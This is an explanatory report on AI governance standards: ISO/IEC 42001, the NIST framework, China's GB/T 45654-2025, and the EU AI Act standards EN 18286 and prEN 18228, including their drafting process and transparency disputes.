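The provider's choice of criterion is limited. Its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and the audit team must know the legal obligations that apply to AI. A criterion that plainly allowed unlawful discrimination should cause problems in the audit. But lawyers can disagree about where unlawful discrimination begins, and it isn't the auditor's job to settle that question.

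The certificate is good evidence that someone at the provider is responsible for the tool, that the company has assessed its risks, and that it has a procedure for correcting mistakes. If an employer finds a gap between men and women after six months, it is better off with a provider that can trace its training data and has a person whose job is to respond.

The certificate doesn't show that the gap is acceptable, that the 400 old applications resemble the ones this employer will get, or that the tool picks people who do the job well. It may not even cover the tool, since the company decides the scope of its management system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a certificate shows that a process was documented and audited, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which is about AI in machines such as robotaxis, makes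 the same point about safety and security. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that certification doesn't automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The best-known document of this kind in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It sets out 72 desired outcomes under four functions. The framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify compliance with it.

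Govern covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture, and it supports the other three functions. Map means establishing the context: what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Measure means testing and tracking the identified risks, with numbers where possible and other methods where not. Manage means deciding which risks to act on, whether the system should go ahead, and how to respond when it fails, including how to switch it off.

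For the shortlisting tool, the employer might name an executive responsible for it (govern) and record that it affects 400 applicants per post, most of whose applications no recruiter will read (map). It could then compare the shortlisting rates of men and women (measure) and stop using the tool if the gap exceeded a set limit (manage). The employer would choose that limit, because NIST deliberately does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

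The NIST framework overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001, which cites it in a note on the roles that people play in an AI system's life. A company must satisfy an auditor to get a 42001 certificate, but it can claim to follow the NIST framework without an audit, although a customer or a regulator can still ask for evidence. Agarwal and Nene criticise both the framework and the AI Act for lacking the detailed procedures that organisations would need to apply them consistently across sectors.

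In 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, which adapts the framework to that use. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026) uses the framework and this profile as a source of technical indicators for risks such as invented facts, leaked industrial secrets and malicious prompts. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a profile on AI and cybersecurity, which builds on its separate Cybersecurity Framework. In February 2026, it started an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

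The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code*, from August 2026, still uses version 1.0. Because a government agency's framework can change with the government, an employer that bases its hiring policy on the NIST text should also write down its own commitment to test for bias.

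### A standard with fixed numbers: China's GB/T 45654-2025

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, covers generative AI services for the public, mainly those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, but providers have a strong reason to meet it because its stated purposes include supporting the official filing and registration of such services.

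The standard contains numerical limits for both the training data and the model's answers:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
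| Model answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% rate for answers are in the main text. The sample sizes and the other rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET, the Washington research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

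The two refusal tests work well together because the second would catch a provider that passed the first by making its model refuse anything sensitive.

### The values behind the numbers

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. The first eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but also promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine more concern discrimination by gender, age, ethnicity, health and so on. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals such as defamation, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

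An assessor can apply the 90% limit without any view on politics, but the definition of a bad answer is political. A model that accurately described a government failure might lose points for harming the national image. The questions that a model should not refuse also reflect a political choice, since they must cover China's political system, culture, history and "heroic martyrs". The appendix also gives the categories different weights. Providers need at least 200 filter keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist core values, but only 100 for each kind of discrimination.

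The limits are also value judgements. The standard allows 100 failures in 1,000 questions and gives no reason for choosing 90% over 95% or 99%. Assessors ask questions meant to provoke bad answers, so the figure doesn't mean that the authorities accept one bad answer in ten during normal use.

### How a model could pass and still discriminate

The 90% rate is calculated across all 31 risks together, so a model can pass while failing every question about one of them. The question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, of which as few as 50 need to be about gender discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 from such a bank would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave sexist answers to all 25 and acceptable answers to everything else would score about 97.5% and pass.

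The refusal test might not catch it either. Its bank needs at least 500 questions, including at least 20 on each kind of discrimination. With a bank of 500, a model that refused all the questions except the 20 on gender would still pass, because its refusal rate would be 96% and the pass mark is 95%. The averages in the VDE label have the same weakness. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, though assessors would need more questions on the rarer risks to get a dependable result.

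The standard also suggests that providers prepare for the test by using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If they retest it with the same questions, a high score may mean only that the model has learned those questions.

### Open requirements or fixed numbers?

The best argument for open requirements is that they have to cover many kinds of organisations and uses. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. No single error rate could suit a shortlisting tool, a film recommender and a system that reads X-rays. Even within hiring, three minutes might be plenty to read a one-page form but far too little for an academic's list of publications. An open standard lets people who know the job choose the limit and change it without waiting for a committee.

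But those people often benefit from a low limit. The provider that chose 60% sells a tool that passes, while a stricter competitor has to spend money fixing the same result. If buyers see only the certificates, the competitor gets no credit for its extra work.

Fixed numbers remove that temptation, because a provider can't argue that its own circumstances justify 85%. They also let two assessors run the same test and compare results. The drawback is that everyone then works towards the number, even where it measures the wrong thing, as the three-minute reading threshold did.

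The two approaches overlap somewhat in practice. The Chinese standard leaves some requirements open to interpretation. Domestic and foreign training data must be "reasonably combined", and the number of staff who monitor a service must suit its scale. ISO sets numbers for auditors' training and experience, but not for the AI systems of the companies they audit.

It helps to separate what to measure from what counts as a pass. A standard for hiring tools could prescribe the measure, such as women's shortlisting rate divided by men's on a recent sample of the employer's own applications. It could require each provider to publish its result and its limit, and leave any legal minimum to lawmakers. Providers could still set different limits, but an employer could see whether a provider had chosen 60% or 80%. A 2023 standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre partly follows this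 approach, since Agarwal and Nene describe it as setting out how to assess and rate the fairness of AI systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires no such publication. The company must make its AI policy and its list of necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". But the certificate must identify the exact version of the statement of applicability, which lists those controls, so an employer can ask for it by name. The employer should also ask for the risk criteria and the test results, because the certificate alone won't show whether the limit was 60% or 80%.

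## How do the European standards turn the AI Act into engineering requirements?

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the provider of the shortlisting tool mostly sets its own targets. In the EU, it must also comply with the AI Act, which classes hiring software as high-risk and sets broad requirements for the software itself. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but neither sets a numerical target.

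Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only "essential requirements", which are the results to achieve or the hazards to deal with, and left the technical details to European standards. EU lawmakers deliberately took the same approach in the AI Act. Its essential requirements concern risk management (Article 9), data (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11), record-keeping (Article 12), information for deployers (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for ensuring that its products comply.

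### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The European Commission (2026) described the route from law to standard in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The route starts when the Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. For the AI Act, it sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards. Once it has a complete draft, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on it, a stage known as the enquiry. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies normally vote again before publication.

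EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to be adopted. Its enquiry draft dates from October 2025. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the final vote closed on 11 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 12 July as the date of adoption.

A published standard gains special legal effect only if it passes a review by the European Commission, which then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the review as a substantive check of whether the standard accurately reflects the law. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

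A provider that follows a cited standard is legally assumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. If a national authority questions the shortlisting tool and the provider has followed a cited standard, the authority has to show why the tool still falls short. A provider that used its own method has to show that the method is good enough. The presumption extends only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", as the European Commission put it in its 2025 request.

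The presumption can also end if the European Parliament or a member state objects that a standard doesn't fully satisfy the essential requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *James Elliott Construction*, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the European Commission must monitor their development in detail. The Commission has seven officials registered as observers on JTC 21, the committee drafting the AI standards, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the required procedure and fits the law. A private committee therefore works out the details of the law, which has led to a dispute over who takes part in the committee's work.

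Providers don't have to use harmonised standards. According to the enquiry draft of EN 18286, a provider can show that it meets an essential requirement through harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself), other standards, or any other technical solution. The draft's example of a technical solution is a method that a maker of AI fall detectors develops from its own risk assessment. A provider that uses other standards or its own solution must justify the choice and supply objective evidence that the system meets the requirement.

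### Which systems need an outside assessor

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, the provider does this itself, so no one outside the company has to examine a shortlisting tool before employers start using it. The provider checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

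Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved and reported to the Commission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III for which notified bodies have a role.

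For AI systems in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the product law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's essential requirements. Adding an AI safety component does not by itself make assessment by a notified body compulsory.

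Missing standards therefore affect providers differently. A lift manufacturer may have to pay a notified body because there is no cited standard on robustness, for example. The provider of the shortlisting tool will assess itself either way, so a missing standard only means more work to justify its methods. But the wording of the standard matters more for this provider, because its own staff will interpret it and no outsider has to confirm their reading.

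The European Union also eased the shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may assess AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Machinery is now treated separately, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law.

### What EN 18286 requires of the provider

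CEN and CENELEC circulated the enquiry draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), nine months before adopting the standard, so individual clauses may have changed. The published abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is close to the draft's scope, but it no longer lists "improvement" among the topics covered and specifies that the standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems.

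The draft defines quality as having characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. This is unusual, because in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, a clumsy hiring tool that recruiters dislike could still have quality, but a tool that unlawfully disadvantages women lacks it, even if employers love how quickly it finds excellent candidates.

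The provider first identifies the legal requirements that apply to its system, then translates them into "AI system requirements", which describe explicit features that engineers can design. These must be complete, unambiguous, consistent with each other, and possible to verify or validate. The provider turns the requirements into specifications and tests the system against them. Its test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and the tests must be reproducible.

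Suppose the provider writes, "Recruiters can effectively oversee the tool." This only repeats the law, and two engineers could build quite different things from it. A better requirement would be that recruiters notice when the tool has ranked an applicant wrongly. To test this, the provider could have 20 recruiters read 60 files each, six of which contain a planted wrong recommendation. It might accept the design if the recruiters catch at least 96 of the 120 planted errors, or 80%.

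The new requirement is clear and testable but incomplete, because it doesn't cover the 340 applications that no recruiter opens. The provider would have to add another requirement for those applications or explain why Article 14 doesn't demand one.

Consistency can be difficult too, since checking the tool for ethnic bias conflicts with protecting applicants' privacy. Data protection law normally prevents companies from processing data on ethnicity, but the AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers. The provider may use such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period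 ends, and record why it needed the data.

The draft also covers what happens after the provider has written its first test plan.

- Suppliers: If the provider builds the tool on another company's language model, it must set criteria for choosing the supplier and check that the model meets its requirements. It remains responsible for any work it outsources.
- Updates: The provider can describe future changes in advance, such as retraining the model every six months, together with the limits that each new version must pass. It can then treat these changes as planned maintenance.
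- Serious incidents: These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and injuries. If the provider finds that the tool has unlawfully discriminated against applicants, it may have to report this to the authorities within 15 days.

### How EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 adapted several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft includes a table showing which parts correspond. But the committee could not simply adopt the international standard. The British standards body BSI (2026) points out that Article 17 requires a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment, and that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides one.

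ISO/IEC 42001 also gives a company more freedom than the draft of EN 18286. A company can leave out an ISO/IEC 42001 control if it justifies the decision from its own risk assessment, while the EN 18286 draft requires the provider to show how it complies with every essential requirement that applies to its system. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will probably find EN 18286 easier to implement, but the certificate doesn't give it a presumption of conformity.

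Both standards leave the threshold to the company. The provider chooses the 80% in the oversight test, because the draft requires a limit but doesn't set its value. An authority could still object that a tool doesn't allow effective oversight if recruiters miss a fifth of its errors. The provider would have to justify that number under the wording of Article 14, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would mainly compare it with the company's own criteria.

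### Which articles the citation covers

A harmonised standard that supports a legal presumption has an Annex ZA, a table that matches its clauses to articles of the law. In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, the table claims coverage of:

- Article 17(1), on the quality management system;
- Article 72, on monitoring a system after it goes on the market;
- the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation.

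The table in the draft of EN 18286 marks Article 17(2), on adapting the quality management system to the provider's size, as "not covered". CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which announces the final standard, also singles out Article 17. The exact coverage depends on the final Annex ZA and any restrictions in the Commission's implementing decision, so a provider should check both before relying on the draft's table.

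The draft's table omits Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15, which cover most of the essential requirements for the AI system itself. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include risk management, but the table lists this requirement as covered only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9.

According to that table, a provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to have proper procedures for writing and testing an oversight requirement. The presumption does not cover whether 80% is enough or whether recruiters can oversee the tool in practice. CEN-CENELEC's claim that the standard "changes everything" is an exaggeration while the standards on the systems themselves are unfinished.

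### Hazards and residual risk in prEN 18228

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026. It is based on product safety methods and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It covers only risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, along with damage to property, the environment or infrastructure that can affect them. The standard is not intended for managing risks such as damage to a provider's reputation from a discrimination scandal.

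The draft distinguishes between a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. Applied to the shortlisting tool, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard, a potential source of harm | The training data contain decisions by recruiters who favoured men |
| Risk scenario, a way in which the hazard could endanger someone | The model learns to mark down gaps in employment, which are more common among women |
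| Hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to the hazard | A well-qualified woman who spent two years caring for a child applies for a job |
| Harm | The tool ranks her below the top 40, and she loses her chance of an interview because of a pattern linked to her sex |

The provider estimates the risk and compares it with its criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the provider must reduce it in the order set by Article 9 of the Act. It must first remove or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, then inform and train deployers. In this example, the provider could remove employment gaps from the model's inputs, have recruiters read an additional random sample of applications, and warn employers about the problem.

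The provider then has to estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains after these measures. Removing employment gaps may not reduce the risk much, for instance, because the model could infer them from the dates of each job. The provider evaluates each residual risk and then the overall residual risk of the system. It continues to collect information after the sale, so complaints from applicants could lead it to revise its estimates.

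The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It includes a process for setting the criteria and an annex on the objective evidence behind them. However, a criterion can be objective without being strict. For example, the provider's 60% limit for the shortlisting rates of women and men is as objective as its competitor's 80% limit.

EU lawmakers required residual risk to be "acceptable" and left the details to standards. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the draft covers too many kinds of system to set one level of acceptable risk for all of them. Somebody still has to choose a level for each, and the committee is leaving that choice to the provider, who profits from selling the system.

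The provider must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If most hiring tools achieve 80%, a provider whose tool achieves 60% will struggle to defend it. But this only helps applicants if the other tools are reasonably fair.

### Can a right be managed like a product hazard?

Product-safety methods were developed for things like saws and pacemakers, and it isn't obvious that they suit a right such as non-discrimination. In the provider's test on 400 old applications, the tool shortlisted 16 of 200 women and 24 of 200 men. If the women and men were equally well qualified, a fair tool would have shortlisted about 20 of each, so about four women, or 2% of those who applied, lost a place. Missing one interview is not usually a catastrophe, so this could easily end up as a low risk in a table of probability and severity.

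The provider would get a different answer if it described the harm differently. If 500 employers each filled one such post, about 2,000 women would lose a place. If the model gives every woman a slightly lower score than a man with the same record, the probability that it treats a woman worse is 100%, even if her score is far from the cut-off. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong in itself will prefer this description. An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex can't defend itself by showing that it rarely does so.

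The probability of this harm is also harder to estimate than that of a physical injury. A person who loses a finger to a saw knows what happened and usually goes to a hospital. A rejected applicant rarely learns how the tool ranked her or the men, so she has little reason to complain. A provider that used complaints to estimate the risk would probably put it far too low.

There is also a reasonable case for the product-safety approach. Most rights are not absolute. EU law allows a practice that indirectly disadvantages women if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. An employer might, for example, justify requiring recent experience for a fast-changing job. Courts weigh such questions only after someone has been harmed and sued, whereas a risk assessment makes the provider consider them before the tool goes on sale. The assessment also helps the provider, who can't test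 everything, decide what to test first. In any case, JTC 21 had little choice, because Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which takes its definition of severity from prEN 18228, doesn't require severity to be a number. For fundamental rights, the provider has to consider the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether it can be put right, and whether the people at risk are children or others whom the system affects disproportionately. A provider that followed this definition could hardly base its risk rating on one woman's interview alone.

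Annex C of prEN 18228 deals specifically with fundamental rights, including how their protection varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. But the annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and contains no requirements. Deciding whether a disadvantage is "appropriate and necessary" is also a legal judgement that courts make after hearing both sides, whereas a risk manager at a software company doesn't hear from the rejected applicants or their lawyers.

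A provider can combine the two approaches by treating some things as unacceptable at any probability. Its criteria could say that the model must never use an applicant's sex, and that any gap between men and women above a set size needs a legal justification. The provider could then use probability and severity to decide which less obvious effects to investigate first. The scope of prEN 18228 allows such criteria, but it also seems to allow a provider to look at the 2%, call the risk low and do nothing more. Requiring a separate legal check for indirect discrimination would be a modest change and would fix most of this problem.

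### The other drafts

The enquiry draft of EN 18286 lists the other standards that JTC 21 planned to support the Act. The table gives the last recorded stage of each.

| Draft | Subject | Part of the AI Act | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 | Draft in October 2025 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Supports Article 10, through prEN 18284 | Draft in October 2025 |
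| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 | Still a draft in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | Draft in October 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Draft in October 2025 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging methods | Supports record-keeping and monitoring | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 and prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating image and language systems | Support Article 15 | Drafts in October 2025 |

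The Commission won't necessarily cite every standard on the list, since some only supply methods for the others. Providers may also be able to use other laws to show compliance. Under certain conditions, a high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting those of the AI Act.

The European Commission must now also ask the standards bodies for further standards that help makers of products such as medical devices comply with the AI Act and the laws that cover their products at the same time.

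### Why the standards are late

The Commission's first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the standards. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so their committee had about nine months to match its drafts to the final law. Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported in April 2025 that the work was behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026. That was uncomfortably close to 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk obligations were due to apply.

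In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the measures aimed to deliver standards by the last quarter of 2026, and a draft that won its enquiry vote could skip the separate formal vote. Skipping it saves time, but national bodies then cannot vote on the text as revised after their comments. EN 18286 did go through a formal vote.

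Despite these measures, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk obligations. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied. Its preamble attributes the postponement to the delayed standards and guidance, and to member states' delays in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act. The obligations for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in products with their own EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

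Supporters of the postponement argued that without it, providers would have had to invent their own ways to comply, at considerable cost, and authorities in different countries might have judged those methods differently. Small companies would have found this hardest, and the European Union also gave them simpler options for technical documentation and quality management. The delay means that people such as job applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection against poorly tested tools. Existing discrimination and data protection laws apply in the meantime, but they don't require providers to test their tools in the way the AI Act will.

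The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, the obligations will apply without them unless lawmakers intervene a second time. The Commission could fill the gaps with common specifications, and providers could still use their own methods and justify them.

Some systems may be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This rule is easy to apply to a lift, but less clear for the shortlisting tool, which the provider retrains on each new employer's hiring decisions. If retraining counts as a significant change, the next customer's version will have to comply in full. If it doesn't, the provider could keep selling versions of a tool that has never gone through the assessment.

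## Who writes the standards, and whose values go into them?

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write the standards that now support the AI Act. Some of its decisions are technical, such as what a log should record, but others affect how the Act protects fundamental rights in practice. For example, if the committee decides that a bias standard covers only some kinds of bias, the provider of the shortlisting tool may never look for the rest.

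### From working group to national vote

JTC 21 has five working groups, which cover strategy, operations, engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) edits for the committee, reports on several drafts as they move through these groups. Experts in a group comment on a draft, and its editor proposes an answer to each comment. Anyone in the group can ask for an answer to be reconsidered. The group then sends its version to the European Commission before the public enquiry opens.

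During the enquiry, any interested person can comment through a national standards body, but only the national bodies vote. To pass, a draft needs support from bodies that represent enough of the population. It also needs support from enough bodies, so a few large countries can't push it through against all the small ones.

A draft can fail the vote, as the one for the quality management standard, EN 18286, did on both counts when its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. It also drew 1,288 comments. Its editor proposed an answer to each, and the working group set aside five days in London in March for the answers that people wanted reconsidered. The revised text then passed the final vote.

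In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to speed up six of the most delayed drafts by having a small group of already active experts finish them. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". CEN-CENELEC consulted the organisations that represent workers and consumers before deciding this, but people who can only object to a finished text have less influence over it than those who write it.

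### Who may speak and who may vote

EU law gives four organisations a special place in this process: ETUC for workers, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small companies. They are called Annex III organisations, after the annex to the EU's standardisation regulation that sets the criteria for them.

| | In the working groups | In the committee | At the enquiry | Vote |
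| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National standards bodies | Appoint experts | Send delegates | Collect comments | Yes |
| Annex III organisations | Take part as experts | Observe | Comment and submit an opinion | No |
| European Commission | Attends and advises, but doesn't draft | Observes | Sees the draft beforehand | No |
| Anyone else | Only by joining, usually through a national body | Only by joining | Comments through a national body | No |

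Only the Annex III organisations have the right to give an opinion on a draft. The opinion can be favourable or unfavourable, and the national bodies see it while they vote, but it doesn't affect the result.

ETUC gave committee officers its view of these rights in January 2026, in a joint presentation, CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026). It welcomed its automatic access to the committees, which it doesn't have at ISO. It rarely uses the right of opinion, which it called "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". To change a vote, it has to persuade the national bodies, but it doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 members of CEN and CENELEC.

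### What it costs to take part

ETUC has about 55 staff, and the equivalent of 3.6 full-time employees oversee its work on standards. Another 14 to 17 experts sit on committees for products ranging from face masks to wind turbines. ETUC joins a committee only if the standard directly affects workers and it has both someone with the right expertise and the resources to stay for several years.

The AI committee takes up a lot of that time. The meetings mentioned in ETUC's February 2026 newsletter add up to about 16 days between early January and mid-March, including a three-day workshop in Delft on data and bias. Experts also have to read the drafts and write comments.

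The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called the business model of standards bodies "pay to play". A company that sells hiring software has to comply with the standards anyway, so it can treat an employee's time on the committee as an investment. A trade union, which has no product to sell, needs outside money to take part.

The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, which covers all their work on standards, including AI. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million for specific projects. The European Commission says the funding offsets most of their costs, but its own evaluation of the standards system lists the length and expense of standard-setting among their main difficulties. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work.

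### Who sits on JTC 21

The committee doesn't publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, compiled its own. By January 2025 it had identified 143 participants. According to Euronews (2025), 55% of them represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24 people). Almost a quarter of these corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Academics made up 16% of the 143, and civil society 9%.

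The list was incomplete. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials who could see the register put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the list left out 57 people, and the corporate share could be anywhere from 39% to 68%. The Commission acknowledged, though, that industry still had the majority.

A year later, however, the Commission cited a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. But only 146 of the 195 people eligible had answered, and ETUC warns that they may not be representative. More than half of 146 could be as few as 74 people, or 38% of the 195, so industry could still have had a majority. Some "independents" may also have ties to industry, since a self-employed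 consultant with corporate clients could choose that label.

Neither count measures influence, because an expert who edits a draft has far more say than one who attends twice a year. Small Business Standards leads the working group for the risk and quality management standards, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, so the Annex III organisations have more influence than you would expect from their numbers. But a small software company may agree with Microsoft about how much testing a provider should have to do.

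### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. These would make the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents public, and require consultants to name their clients and the Commission to do more to balance the interests on the committee.

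The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she sent the Commission's president 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of the members and their employers. The Commission had earlier told the Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards "or the way in which they produce it". Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

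In February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that it could not interfere with the technical content. On transparency, it gave little ground:

- Membership: The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission said it had no documents showing whom the experts work for.
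- Conflicts of interest: Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have none. The same rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge.
- Minutes and drafts: Disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which hold rights in the texts.

In an annex to this reply, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule that working documents should stay within the participating bodies. Their code of conduct also limits what participants may reveal about who said what. But CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

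The point about conflicts of interest is a good argument against excluding people, but the Observatory had also asked for something milder, a public list of experts' employers. An expert listed as working for IBM could still contribute, and outsiders could check the Commission's claims about balance. At present, even the Commission can't do that from the committee's own register.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied either. In April 2026, she wrote that important issues remained and asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to require more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

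Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, she publicised this request in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

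The Observatory therefore lost on the formal question but won some support on transparency. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to follow her suggestions, and the Commission would have to persuade two private organisations.

### Paying to read a standard with legal effect

CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright in their standards, and the national standards bodies sell them. Charging for a voluntary technical document is ordinary, but it is harder to defend when the document helps determine whether a company has complied with the law, because people should be able to read the law without buying it.

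Two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, took this argument to the EU's Court of Justice after the Commission refused to give them copies of some harmonised standards. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled in their favour. It held that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

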